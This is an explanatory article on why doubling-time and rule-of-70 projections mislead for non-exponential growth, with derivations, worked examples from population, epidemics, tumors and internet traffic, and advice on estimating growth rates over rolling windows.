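# Why doubling-time projections fail for non-exponential growth, and how to extrapolate growth trends more reliably

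## Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity's doubling time is the time it takes to become twice as large. Demographers quote doubling times for populations, epidemiologists for outbreaks, and engineers and investors for computing power or company sales. If a town doubles every 20 years, it will double three times in 60 years and reach eight times its present size. This holds as long as the town grows by the same percentage every year, which is called exponential growth. Few quantities grow this way for long. When the percentage changes, a projection that keeps doubling at the old rate becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes.

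### Size, increase and growth rate

The size of a quantity, written S, is how much of it there is at a given date. Its absolute increase is the amount that a stretch of time adds, in the same units as the size: people, dollars, kilowatt-hours. The growth rate is the increase per unit of time divided by the current size,

r = (1/S)(dS/dt),

where dS/dt is the speed at which S is changing at that moment. It is a relative measure, usually in percent per year. Sweden's population rose by about 85,000 in 2009. With 9.3 million people in the country, that was a growth rate of 0.91%, according to PRB's *Population Handbook*, a primer from the Population Reference Bureau in Washington.

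The series 100, 110, 121 has a constant growth rate, while the series 100, 110, 120 has a constant increase. Both start with a step of 10, which is 10%. In the first series, each step adds 10% of the current value, so the steps grow from 10 to 11 to 12.1. In the second, each step adds 10, so the growth rate falls from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3%. The series differ by only 1 after two steps, but after ten steps they stand at 259 and 200, and after fifty at about 11,700 and 600. The first two values, 100 and 110, are not enough to tell whether the growth rate or the increase is constant.

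The growth rate and the absolute increase can also move in opposite directions. United Nations estimates in *A Guide to Global Population Projections* (O'Neill, Balk and colleagues, 2001) show that the growth rate of the world's population peaked in the late 1960s at a little over 2% a year, but the yearly increase kept rising until the late 1980s, when it reached about 86 million people. The increase kept rising because the smaller percentage applied to a much larger population.

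Exponential growth is growth at a constant growth rate, which can be fast or slow. In an example from *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to the growth of epidemics, one drop of water that doubles every ten seconds overflows an Olympic pool in six minutes, but after five minutes the pool is only about 1.5% full.

### The logarithmic scale

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the gap between 0 and 2,500 is as wide as the gap between 2,500 and 5,000. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the gap between 10 and 100 is as wide as the gap between 100 and 1,000. A series that grows by a constant factor therefore rises by the same height at every step on a logarithmic axis and forms a straight line.

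The natural logarithms of 100, 110 and 121 are 4.605, 4.700 and 4.796, which rise by 0.095 each time and so plot as a straight line. For 100, 110 and 120, the second rise is only 0.087, so the line begins to flatten. The slope of the line is the growth rate, because the rate of change of ln S is (1/S)(dS/dt). On a logarithmic scale, the line is therefore straight when the growth rate is constant, bends downwards when the rate is falling, and bends upwards when it is rising.

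Reading such graphs takes some practice. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that volunteers often misread individual values on a logarithmic axis because they assumed the small tick marks were evenly spaced. The same axis helped them compare curves and predict which would grow more. With a linear axis, around 40% got that question wrong.

### The doubling time and the rule of 70

A quantity that grows exponentially follows the formula S = S0·e^(rt), where S0 is its size at the start, t is the time since then and e is the constant 2.718. Call the doubling time T. After a time T the size is 2·S0, so

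2·S0 = S0·e^(rT).

Dividing both sides by S0 and taking natural logarithms gives ln 2 = rT, so T = ln 2 / r. Since ln 2 is 0.693, the doubling time is 69.3 divided by the growth rate in percent. Rounding 69.3 up to 70 gives the rule of 70. Under this rule, a quantity doubles in about 70 years at 1% a year, 35 years at 2%, and 23 years at 3%.

The doubling time does not depend on S0 or the starting date, so a single number can describe the whole curve. A population that grows at 3% a year takes 23 years to go from one million to two million, and the same 23 years to go from eight million to sixteen million. However, the derivation assumes that r stays constant from the start to T, and in the second small series it does not. That series takes 10 steps to go from 100 to 200, then 20 more to reach 400 and another 40 to reach 800. Applying the rule of 70 to its first step, a 10% increase, gives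 a doubling time of 7 steps.

The r in the formula is a continuous rate, which compounds at every instant, whereas newspapers and statistical offices usually quote the change from one day or year to the next. In a Covid-19 example from *How to work out doubling time* (Freiberger, 2021), a continuous rate of 0.33 per day means that cases rise 39% from one day to the next and double in 2.1 days, not the three days that the rate might suggest. For a rate that compounds once a year, the exact doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + r). Rosenfeld, in *A quick note on doubling time*, explains that the simple rule still works at low rates because ln(1 + r) is then almost equal to r. Some people divide 72 instead of 70, which is more accurate at rates around 8%.

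| Growth per period | Exact doubling time | 70 / rate | 72 / rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.7 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| 8% | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| 26% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

These errors of rounding are small next to the error that comes from a growth rate that changes.

A projection by doublings counts how many doubling times fit into the horizon, the length of time being projected. At 3% a year, a town doubles in about 23.4 years, so a town of one million would grow to two, four, eight and then sixteen million in about 94 years. If the horizon is not a whole number of doublings, the size is multiplied by 2^(t/T), where t is the horizon and T is the doubling time. Fifty years at 3% is about 2.13 doublings, which makes the town about 4.4 times as large.

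Projecting from a doubling time worked for Britain's early Covid-19 epidemic, then failed when growth slowed. In *Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, Richard Stevens and colleagues plot the logarithm of confirmed cases from 23 February to 23 March 2020. The points lie close to a straight line with a slope of 0.251 per day, which gives a doubling time of 2.76 days. If this is rounded to three days, about 50 cases at the end of February become 12,800 on 24 March, after eight doublings. The actual count reached 12,647 on 23 March, though the explainer dates from September, so its writers already knew the March figures. Four more doublings, over another twelve days, would have brought more than 200,000 hospital cases in a country with a little over 100,000 hospital beds. The government imposed a lockdown and the growth rate fell, so this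 never happened.

### What doubling times do well

Most people get little sense of speed from a percentage growth rate. PRB asks whether 3% is fast or slow, and offers the doubling time as a "more vivid" measure. Experiments support this. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) measured how much wording affects exponential growth bias, psychologists' term for the tendency to extend a steepening curve as though it were a straight line.

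In March 2020, researchers gave students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or mathematics, a scenario in which a country has 974 infections, and asked for the number 30 days later. They told 116 students that infections grow by 26% a day and another 111 that infections double every three days. Both descriptions fit the same curve, and the right answer is about one million. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, and 90% of the first group guessed too low, compared with 67% of the second. Adding 26% of the original 974 every day, without compounding, gives about 8,600, so the typical answer in the first group was much closer to linear growth than to the correct answer. Students in the second group could count ten doublings in their heads.

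When Schonger and Sele asked other groups how long the country would take to reach a million infections, the median answer was the correct 30 days under both wordings, though fewer students overestimated the time when given the doubling time. Knowing about the bias was not enough to avoid it. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a further analysis of the same data, reports that more than four fifths of the students in both groups that had estimated case numbers expected most others to guess too low.

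The participants were students working without calculators, and their fee did not depend on getting the answer right, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a health ministry. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to doubt that doubling times help people grasp compounding. But the researchers made the scenario exponential, so the experiment does not test whether a real series will keep to one doubling time. Schonger and Sele also warn against the idea that all growth must be either linear or exponential.

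### Nielsen's objection

Ron Nielsen, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, argues in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) that the doubling time is constant only for exponential growth. Applying it or the rule of 70 to any other growth implicitly assumes that the growth is exponential, and he calls projections made this way "meaningless and misleading". The growth rate at one date is enough to predict exponential growth, but predicting any other kind requires studying how the growth rate has changed over a sufficiently long period.

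Nielsen makes this point while arguing that the world's population and economy grew faster than exponentially for most of history. The objection does not depend on that argument, because it follows from the derivation of T = ln 2 / r, which assumes a constant r. People who share none of Nielsen's views on history also accept it. Although PRB favors doubling times, it warns that they cannot be used to project future population, since growth rates change over the decades.

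Nielsen goes too far in saying that nobody should ever use a doubling time to describe non-exponential growth. A current doubling time is the current growth rate in other units, and PRB does no harm by using it to show roughly how fast a population is growing now. By the rule of 70, Poland's 2009 growth rate of 0.08% corresponds to a doubling time of 875 years. This conveys that Poland was hardly growing, and nobody takes it as a forecast for 2884. Nielsen's earlier paper, *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015), sets a practical requirement that is easier to defend and leaves room for this use. Under that requirement, descriptions of non-exponential growth should show how the growth rate or doubling time changes with time or size instead of giving a single value.

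### Projection and forecast

Whether a doubling-time calculation is wrong also depends on whether its maker presents it as a projection or a forecast. O'Neill and colleagues explain that demographers who distinguish the two define a projection as the numerical consequences of a set of assumptions, with no claim that those consequences are likely. A forecast is the projection that someone considers most likely. For example, PRB calculates that the world's population, which was growing at 1.2% a year in 2010, would reach nearly 20 billion by 2100 at that rate. The calculation is sound as a projection but would be a bad forecast, and PRB adds that no one expects the population to grow that much.

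Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *Introduction: The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts*, call the distinction between projections and forecasts false. They argue that demographers publish only one or a few of the many projections they could make, surely the ones they think likely, and that users need a forecast and treat whatever they receive as one. This criticism is fair when a preferred middle projection is published without any comment on its likelihood. It is weaker when applied to the 20 billion, or to the United Nations' constant-fertility scenario, which PRB describes as illustrative. The distinction is worth keeping if the person who makes a projection states the assumption behind it and says whether they believe it. "If the growth rate stays at 3%, the town will have sixteen million people in 93 years" is a projection. Without the condition it is a forecast, and the forecaster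 has to justify assuming a constant growth rate.

Nielsen's alternative, set out in *Application of Differential Equations in Projecting Growth Trajectories* (2017), is to describe past growth rates as a function of time or size and calculate future size from that function. A fuller procedure measures growth rates over a long window of past data, identifies the type of growth they fit, and projects from the trend in the growth rate instead of its latest value. It then tests the method on recent data left out of the fit and gives the projection as a range.

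## Why a growth rate taken at one date misleads

Suppose three quantities each have size 1 today and are growing at 10% a year. Their formulas are (1 + 0.05t)², e^(0.1t) and 1/(1 − 0.05t)², where t is the number of years from now. The unrounded rule of 70, which divides 69.3 by the growth rate, gives all three a doubling time of 6.9 years. Only the exponential quantity, e^(0.1t), doubles in that time. The quantity (1 + 0.05t)² takes 8.3 years, and 1/(1 − 0.05t)² takes 5.9.

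| Formula | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 20 | First doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.21 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 | 8.3 years |
| e^(0.1t) | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 6.9 years |
| 1/(1 − 0.05t)² | 1.23 | 1.78 | 4 | infinite | 5.9 years |

The three quantities start at the same size, each growing at 10% a year. After two years their sizes differ by about 2%, a gap that ordinary counting errors could hide. After ten years the largest is 1.8 times the smallest, and the growth rates are 6.7%, 10% and 20%. Because the rates were equal at the start, telling the quantities apart requires a growth rate from at least one other date.

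The function (1 + 0.05t)² is sub-exponential, meaning its growth rate falls as it grows, so each doubling takes longer than the last. In contrast, 1/(1 − 0.05t)² is super-exponential because its growth rate rises and its doublings get shorter. It is also hyperbolic, meaning it reaches infinity at a finite date, here after 20 years.

### The growth order

All three formulas are solutions of one equation,

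dS/dt = rS^p,

in which r and p are constants. The exponent p is the growth order. Dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate at size S is rS^(p−1). It therefore falls with size when p is below 1, stays at r when p is exactly 1, and rises with size when p is above 1. In the example r is 0.1 for every quantity, and p is 1/2 for (1 + 0.05t)², 1 for e^(0.1t) and 3/2 for 1/(1 − 0.05t)².

To solve the equation for any p other than 1, divide by S^p and integrate from a starting size of 1. The result is

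S = [1 + (1 − p)rt]^(1/(1−p)).

With r = 0.1 and p = 1/2, size grows by a factor of (1 + 0.05t)² in t years. With p = 3/2, the factor is (1 − 0.05t)⁻², which becomes infinite after 20 years. For any growth order p above 1, the formula gives an infinite size after 1/((p − 1)r) years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth must depart from the formula before then, as world population did from a well-known formula of 1960.

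The growth order often reflects how the parts of a quantity contribute to its growth. *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) takes its equation from the chemistry of molecules that help to make copies of themselves. If every molecule kept doing this, the growth order p would be 1. Experiments gave 1/2, because some of the copies clump together and stop taking part. A growth order of 2 arises when growth depends on meetings between pairs, as the mathematician Vito Volterra pointed out in 1938 for animals that have to find a mate.

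Epidemics can also have a growth order of 1/2. *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease* (Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell, 2015) uses the same equation for the cumulative number of cases. A growth order of 0 means the same number of new cases every week, and 1/2 means that total cases grow with the square of time. *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2015) explains how quadratic growth can happen. If people infect only their nearest neighbors, the disease spreads outwards and new infections happen at the edge of the infected patch. The length of that edge grows only with the square root of the patch's area.

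A small departure of p from 1 matters over a long horizon. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry propose that banks pay sub-exponential interest, so that debts do not outgrow the economy. Starting at 5% a year, one euro grows 148-fold in a century with p = 1 but 87-fold with p = 0.95. After the first ten years with p = 0.95, the growth rate has fallen only from 5% to 4.9%, which few people would notice in real data. The growth rate is also lower for larger sums, so a billion euros under the same rule would grow only 5.5-fold in a century.

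### The next doubling

The growth order determines how far wrong the rule of 70 is. Let today's size be 1, so that r is today's growth rate. Setting S = 2 in the solution gives the time to the next doubling,

T = (2^(1−p) − 1) / ((1 − p)r).

The rule of 70 estimates the doubling time as ln 2 / r, where r is the current relative growth rate. If a quantity x grows according to dx/dt ∝ x^p, its true doubling time is also inversely proportional to r, so the ratio of the two times depends only on p. At p = 1/2, the true doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the estimate, whether the quantity is growing at 1% or 50%. Each doubling multiplies r by 2^(p−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long.

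In the table below, t is the time since a power-law curve was at zero, D is the time left until a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity, and x is the share of its ceiling that a logistic curve has reached.

| Kind of growth | Growth rate now | Rule-of-70 doubling time | True next doubling | Each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, S = t (p = 0) | 1/t | 0.69t | t | 2 times as long |
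| Square, S = t² (p = 1/2) | 2/t | 0.35t | 0.41t | 1.41 times as long |
| Cubic, S = t³ (p = 2/3) | 3/t | 0.23t | 0.26t | 1.26 times as long |
| Exponential (p = 1) | r | 0.69/r | 0.69/r | the same |
| Hyperbolic, S = 1/D² (p = 3/2) | 2/D | 0.35D | 0.29D | 0.71 times as long |
| Hyperbolic, S = 1/D (p = 2) | 1/D | 0.69D | 0.5D | half as long |
| Logistic | r(1 − x) | 0.69/(r(1 − x)) | ln[2(1 − x)/(1 − 2x)]/r | longer each time, then never |

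A quantity that follows the power law S = t^m has the growth rate m/t at time t. It doubles after a further time T, where (t + T)^m = 2t^m, so T = t(2^(1/m) − 1). Chowell and colleagues instead give the doubling time of such an outbreak as t·ln 2/m, and Viboud and colleagues describe it as proportional to the same expression. That expression is the rule-of-70 estimate, ln 2 divided by the current growth rate, which assumes that the rate stays constant. If cases grow with the square of time, the rate falls and they take about 20% longer to double than this estimate.

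The hyperbola S = 1/D, where D falls linearly with time, doubles when D halves, so each doubling takes half of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Nielsen works through an example with S = 1/(7.061 − 0.003398t), where t is the calendar year and S is in billions. This curve reaches infinity in 2078. In his rounded figures, its doubling time is 540 years from AD 1000, 490 years from 1100 and 40 years from 2000. The rule of 70 gives 747, 678 and 54 years. It overstates each doubling time by 39% before rounding, because it gives 0.693 of the time left instead of 0.5.

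Repeated doubling would give a poor projection even if it started from the correct doubling time. From AD 1000 to 2000 the curve grows 13.8-fold, while doubling every 539 years gives only 3.6-fold growth. Assuming that later doublings will take as long as the next one causes a much larger error than using the rule of 70 to estimate the next one.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) describes the same shrinkage using the growth time, which is 1 divided by the growth rate. On the hyperbola S = 1/D, the growth time equals the time left. The growth time of the world's population was about 300 years three hundred years ago and about 200 years two hundred years ago. According to the paper, this pattern has to end when the time left becomes comparable to a human life span.

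### A series that never doubles again

Logistic growth follows dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K), where K is the ceiling. Its relative growth rate starts near r and falls linearly with S, reaching zero at the ceiling. If x = S/K is the fraction of the ceiling already filled, the ratio of filled to unfilled, x/(1 − x), grows exponentially at the rate r. When x doubles, this ratio is multiplied by 2(1 − x)/(1 − 2x), and the time this takes is the doubling time in the table.

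For a quantity that grew at 10% a year when it was small, the two calculations compare as follows.

| Share of ceiling reached | Rule-of-70 doubling time | True next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 years | 8.1 years |
| 25% | 9.2 years | 11.0 years |
| 40% | 11.6 years | 17.9 years |
| 45% | 12.6 years | 24.0 years |
| 50% | 13.9 years | never |
| 80% | 34.7 years | never |

Once the quantity reaches half the ceiling, it cannot double again, because it approaches the ceiling without reaching it. The absolute increase per year is largest at this point, so an observer could not tell from the size of the increases that the quantity will not double again.

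*Logistic growth model and modeling of factors for COVID-19 community case transmission* (Diouf and Ndiaye, 2020) fits a logistic curve to Covid-19 cases in Senegal that health workers could not trace to a source. The curve has a ceiling of about 5,100 cases and an early growth rate of 3.4% a day, enough to double cases every 20 days at first. On 14 September 2020 it stood at 3,638 cases and was growing at just under 1% a day. By the rule of 70, cases would double to 7,276 in 72 days, well above the ceiling. If growth is logistic, cases cannot double once they pass half the ceiling. But the ceiling is an estimate that a new wave of infection can raise, and five days later the curve was already 5% above the actual count.

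### How the error builds

In many series the growth rate drifts up or down over decades, and the drift is enough to work out the error without knowing the growth order. Suppose the growth rate is r today and falls by c every year, so that it is r − ct after t years. Adding up the growth rates over T years gives

ln(S/S0) = rT − cT²/2.

A projection at the fixed rate r leaves out the second term. It therefore overshoots by the factor

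e^(cT²/2).

*Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) uses the term "second-order exponential" for a series whose growth rate changes linearly with time. The factor by which a projection overshoots does not depend on the starting rate r, so the same drift in the rate affects fast and slow growers equally. The exponent of that factor grows with the square of the horizon, so doubling the horizon quadruples it.

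If a quantity's growth rate starts at 2% a year and falls by 0.03 percentage points each year, the first year's drop to 1.97% is easy to miss.

| Years ahead | Size at a fixed 2% | Size with the falling rate | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.40 | 6% |
| 35 | 2.01 | 1.68 | 20% |
| 50 | 2.72 | 1.87 | 45% |
| 67 | 3.82 | 1.95 | 96% |
| 100 | 7.39 | 1.65 | 348% |

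Suppose a quantity is growing at 2% a year, and that rate falls by 0.03 percentage points each year. The rule of 70 gives a doubling in 35 years, but the quantity never doubles. Its growth rate reaches zero after 67 years, when it is 1.95 times its starting size, and after that it shrinks. If the rate fell by only 0.01 points a year, the quantity would double after 38 years, and at 0.02 points, after 45. In general, a quantity whose growth rate starts at r and falls by c each year (both as decimals) doubles only if r²/(2c) is at least ln 2. For a starting rate of 2%, the fall can be at most about 0.029 points a year.

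Projecting world population from its peak growth rate gives a doubling time that is too short. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), the growth rate peaked at 2.2% in 1962 and 1963 and has since halved. At the peak rate, the population would double in 32 years. The fastest doubling on record, from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 5 billion in 1987, took 37 years, because the rate was near its peak for only part of that time. The United Nations projects that the population will reach 10 billion in 2058, 71 years after it reached 5 billion.

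A fall of 1.1 points over 60 years is about 0.018 points a year. PRB's calculation carries the 2010 growth rate of 1.2% forward 90 years to 2100, and over that period the formula gives an overshoot of 2.1 times. Dividing PRB's total of nearly 20 billion by 2.1 gives a little under 10 billion. The UN projection reported by Our World in Data peaks at 10.4 billion in 2086. Both lower figures are also projections, but they come from different methods, and both imply that using a fixed rate roughly doubles the result.

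The error also occurs when someone projects a growth rate backwards. In *Growth kinetics of high-grade serous ovarian cancer*, Narayanan, Buddenkotte and colleagues (2025) measured tumors on repeated scans of 34 patients, usually about a month apart. Growing tumors in the ovaries and pelvis had a median doubling time of 2.2 months. Assuming a constant growth rate, the team estimated that these tumors had typically taken 66 months to grow from a single cell to their size at the first scan. Assuming a Gompertz curve, in which the growth rate declines exponentially with time, they estimated 20 months, because small tumors grow faster on that curve. For tumors in the omentum, a fold of fatty tissue in the abdomen, the estimates were 47 months with a constant rate and 15 months with a Gompertz curve.

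Nobody observed these tumors starting, so the gap is between two models' estimates. Still, studies of animals and patients support the Gompertz form, and the choice of model matters for screening because a tumor that takes 20 months to become visible leaves much less time to screen than one that takes 66.

### Doubling times as a local description

Nielsen argues that using a doubling time to describe non-exponential growth is "as useful as describing the cuttlefish as, for instance, a green animal". The comparison is a good one because cuttlefish change color, but it supports a weaker conclusion than "meaningless", the word he uses. A doubling time can be accurate for one date, and a series of them can show how growth is changing, just as repeated observations of a cuttlefish show how its color is changing.

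A current doubling time only restates the current growth rate, so if it is meaningless for non-exponential growth, the growth rate is too. Nielsen does not think the growth rate is meaningless, since he plots it against time for a hyperbola to show how hyperbolic growth differs from exponential growth.

Researchers who study epidemics and tumors routinely treat doubling time as a measure of growth at a particular time. *Comparative visualization of epidemiological data during various stages of a pandemic* (2021) recalculates the doubling time of Covid-19 deaths every day from that day's percentage increase, and calls it "a time-local quantity". At the end of March 2020 it was longest in Italy, then Spain, then the United States, and it was lengthening in all three, which showed that growth was slowing. Early in an outbreak the daily figure fluctuates widely because death counts are small.

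*GrowthPredict*, a software toolbox for fitting growth curves, reports the sequence of doubling times with a margin of uncertainty. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* recommends a similar approach, showing how the doubling time changes.

Tumor researchers were careful about this long before Covid-19. Laird (1965), in *Dynamics of Tumour Growth*, compared 19 animal tumors when each had reached 13.7% of its limiting size. She labelled their doubling times "instantaneous" and warned that they would lengthen during the doubling itself. On her Gompertz curve, the next doubling from that point takes 23% longer than the instantaneous value, ln 2 / r. Her earlier paper of the same title shows that the lengthening varies. On the curve for one mouse tumor with about 18 doublings ahead of it, the second doubling took 1.06 times as long as the first. For another, with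 fewer than five ahead, it took 1.44 times as long.

Part of the confusion comes from using "doubling time" for three different numbers, which are equal only under exponential growth. For example, the quantity (1 + 0.05t)² reaches size 4 after 20 years. Its last doubling, from 2 to 4, took 11.7 years. It is now growing at 5% a year, so its current doubling time is 13.9 years, which is how long it would take to double if that rate held. Its next doubling, from 4 to 8, will actually take 16.6 years. Our World in Data's chart of world population shows completed doublings and PRB's handbook gives current doubling times, but a forecast needs the length of the next doubling.

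Two objections to local doubling times are stronger than the charge that they are meaningless. First, people can mistake them for forecasts. A growth rate of 2% a year describes the present, but "doubles every 35 years" sounds like a statement about the next 35 years. For this reason, *On COVID-19 Modelling* asks journalists to add that a doubling time makes sense only during an exponential outbreak. Second, doubling times become awkward as growth approaches zero. A fall in the growth rate from 0.2% to 0.1% lengthens the doubling time from 350 to 700 years, and at zero growth it is infinite.

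*On COVID-19 Modelling* points out that in a simple epidemic model, each doubling of the doubling time halves the gap between the infection rate and the recovery rate. However many times a government achieves this, the gap stays above zero and the outbreak keeps growing. A government that tracks the growth rate can see how far that rate is from zero. Growth rates are therefore better for studying a trend, though doubling times are better for telling the public how fast something is growing now.

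### How far ahead a fixed rate works

According to *Inferring time-dependent population growth rates in cell cultures undergoing adaptation*, a doubling time becomes less accurate the further a culture strays from exponential growth. The table gives the error of a fixed-rate projection after half, one and two current doubling times, calculated from the growth-order equation. A plus sign means the projection is too high.

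| True growth | Half a doubling time | One doubling time | Two doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | +5% | +18% | +68% |
| Sub-exponential (p = 1/2) | +3% | +10% | +40% |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic (p = 3/2) | −3% | −15% | −62% |
| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | −8% | −39% | already infinite |
| Logistic, now at half its ceiling | +6% | +25% | +113% |

Someone who knows only the current growth rate can reasonably project ahead by up to half the current doubling time, or 35 divided by the growth rate in percent. The error then stays within 8% for growth orders from 0 to 2, and for logistic growth that has not passed half its ceiling. The error is larger nearer the ceiling, about 18% for a quantity that has reached four fifths of it. This limit works only if no sudden change interrupts the growth.

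If the drift in the growth rate is known, the error formula gives a more exact limit on the horizon. To keep the error to about 10%, the horizon should be at most √(20/c) years, where c is the yearly change in the growth rate in percentage points. The limit is 26 years for the quantity growing at 2%, whose growth rate falls by 0.03 points a year. For the world's population, whose growth rate falls by 0.018 points a year, it is 33 years, close to the 29 years from the half-doubling limit at the 2010 growth rate.

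For the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013, Chowell and colleagues recommend that forecasts assuming exponential growth extend no more than two to four generations of the disease, or one to two months. National case counts in Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia grew almost exponentially for a time, but growth within most districts was sub-exponential from early on. The national curves looked exponential partly because the disease was reaching a new district every 10 to 13 days, which could not go on for long.

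Their limit is looser than half a doubling time. Early estimates were that each case infected 1.5 to 2.5 others, so four generations could contain two to five doublings. The limit suits a crisis in which officials need a figure for next month and can accept a large error. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, found that most models overestimated the size of the epidemic, which ended with 28,610 reported cases. The assumption of exponential growth was only part of the reason. People also changed their behavior, and aid arrived, which the alarming early forecasts probably helped to bring about. They conclude that early forecasts more than a few weeks ahead are best treated as scenarios.

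## Measuring growth rates over a long window

A growth rate from one date cannot show whether the rate is rising or falling. A projection needs a series of growth rates, all calculated from the same data and going as far back as the data allow. To build the series, an analyst chooses one definition of the quantity, keeps to it, and decides whether to follow a running total or the amount added in each period. The analyst then calculates growth rates over a window that moves forward through the data and plots them against time.

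### One definition of the quantity

Measures that people treat as interchangeable can grow at very different rates. Andrew Odlyzko's *Internet growth* gives an example from SWITCH, the network that connects Swiss universities. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic from the United States on the network's transatlantic link grew by 88% a year, or about 20-fold overall, while the link's capacity grew by 165% a year, or about 100-fold overall. Both are fair measures of the network's growth, but a growth rate calculated from traffic at the start and capacity at the end would not describe either.

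An incomplete count still gives the right growth rate if it always captures the same share of the total, because that share cancels out when one count is divided by another. If the share changes, the measured growth rate is wrong. For example, if a health service finds 70% of cases at the start of a window and 90% at the end, its count rises by 29% even if the true number of cases stays the same.

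### Totals and flows

A flow is the amount added in each week, quarter or year, such as new infections or quarterly sales. A cumulative total is the sum of the flow so far. Under steady exponential growth, the two grow at the same rate, so a forecaster can use either. When growth slows, the total's growth rate falls later than the flow's.

Suppose a flow has grown at a rate r for a long time and then levels off at F per year. At that moment the total is F/r. After another t years it is F/r + Ft, and its growth rate is

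F / (F/r + Ft) = r/(1 + rt).

If r was 100% a year until the flow stopped growing, the total is still growing at 50% a year one year later and at 33% a year two years later. The total also keeps rising while the flow falls, as long as the flow stays above zero. Subtracting each total from the next recovers the flow. The flow looks rougher than the total because summing smooths out fluctuations, but it is the better series for spotting a change. Many flows vary with the seasons, so both ends of a window should fall at the same time of year.

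### Rolling growth rates

The growth rate over a window that runs from time t1 to time t2 is

r = ln(S2/S1) / (t2 − t1),

where S1 and S2 are the sizes at the two ends. Moving the window forward one step at a time gives a rolling growth rate. Nielsen's formula in *Application of Differential Equations in Projecting Growth Trajectories* divides the increase by the starting size instead, which is simpler and works well when each step is small. Over larger steps the logarithm is safer. A quantity that doubles one year and halves the next has growth rates of +100% and −50% by the simple method, which average +25% although the quantity has not changed. With logarithms the two rates are +69% and −69%, and they average zero. For the same reason, the logarithmic rate over ten years is exactly the average of the ten yearly rates inside it.

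*The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) lists the Internet traffic flowing into the University of Waterloo in Canada, measured in the busiest month of each term. This traffic rose from 453 megabytes a day in March 1993 to 24,676 in March 1998, but its growth rate depends heavily on the window used to calculate it.

| Window | Length | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
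|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 1997 | 4 months | 213% | 3.9 months |
| November 1997 to March 1998 | 4 months | 0.7% | 104 years |
| March 1996 to March 1997 | 1 year | 46% | 18 months |
| March 1997 to March 1998 | 1 year | 77% | 10.8 months |
| March 1993 to March 1998 | 5 years | 80% | 10.4 months |

Extrapolating from the autumn of 1997 alone would have predicted more than eightfold traffic growth in a year, while the following four months would have suggested that growth had stopped. Both windows are too short, and they also compare different terms of the university year.

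On a graph, each rate belongs at the middle of its window. If the growth rate is changing steadily, the average over the past ten years equals the rate five years ago. The world's population growth rate falls by about 0.018 percentage points a year, so a ten-year average overstates the current rate by only 0.09 points. The delay can matter much more for a young company.

### Noise

Suppose each measurement of a population can be wrong by about 10%, so that its logarithm is uncertain by about 0.1. If the errors at the two ends of the window are independent, the difference between the logarithms is uncertain by √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. Dividing by the length of the window gives the uncertainty of the annual growth rate, which is 14 percentage points for a one-year window and 1.4 points for a ten-year window. Growth of 2% a year would be undetectable over one year and barely detectable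 over ten.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the values in the window reduces the uncertainty further, because the result no longer depends on only two values. With eleven yearly values and the same 10% errors, the uncertainty falls from 1.4 percentage points to about 0.95.

Estimates of traffic on the American Internet backbones, the long-distance lines that join local networks together, show the same effect. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates monthly traffic each December at 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes in 1997, 5,000 to 8,000 in 1998, and 20,000 to 35,000 in 2000. Given these ranges, traffic could have grown by a factor of 1.25 to 3.2 in the first year. Averaged over all three years, the range narrows to between 1.7 and 2.4 a year.

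### How long the window should be

A longer window reduces the effect of noise on a growth estimate, but it may mix periods with different growth patterns. In 2007, the econometricians Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann studied this trade-off in series with a break, a date at which the underlying pattern changes. They showed that keeping some data from before the break can improve forecasts, even when its date is known. The older data bias the estimate because they come from a different pattern, but they also make it less noisy.

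To see when this works, suppose the growth rate changed three years ago and has been constant since. If measurements have 10% errors, a window of T years has noise of 14.1/T points. If the rate changed by d points, a window longer than three years also has a bias of d(T − 3)/T, because T − 3 of its years come from before the change. The table shows the typical error in the estimate of today's growth rate, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squares of the noise and the bias.

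| Window | Change of 3 points, 10% errors | Change of 10 points, 10% errors | Change of 3 points, 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 years | 3.6 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 years | 3.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 20 years | 2.6 | 8.5 | 2.6 |

If the data are noisy and the growth rate changed slightly three years ago, the best window for estimating the current rate is about ten years, even though seven of those years predate the change. If the change was large, the best window is about four years. If the data are precise, including any year from before the change makes the estimate worse.

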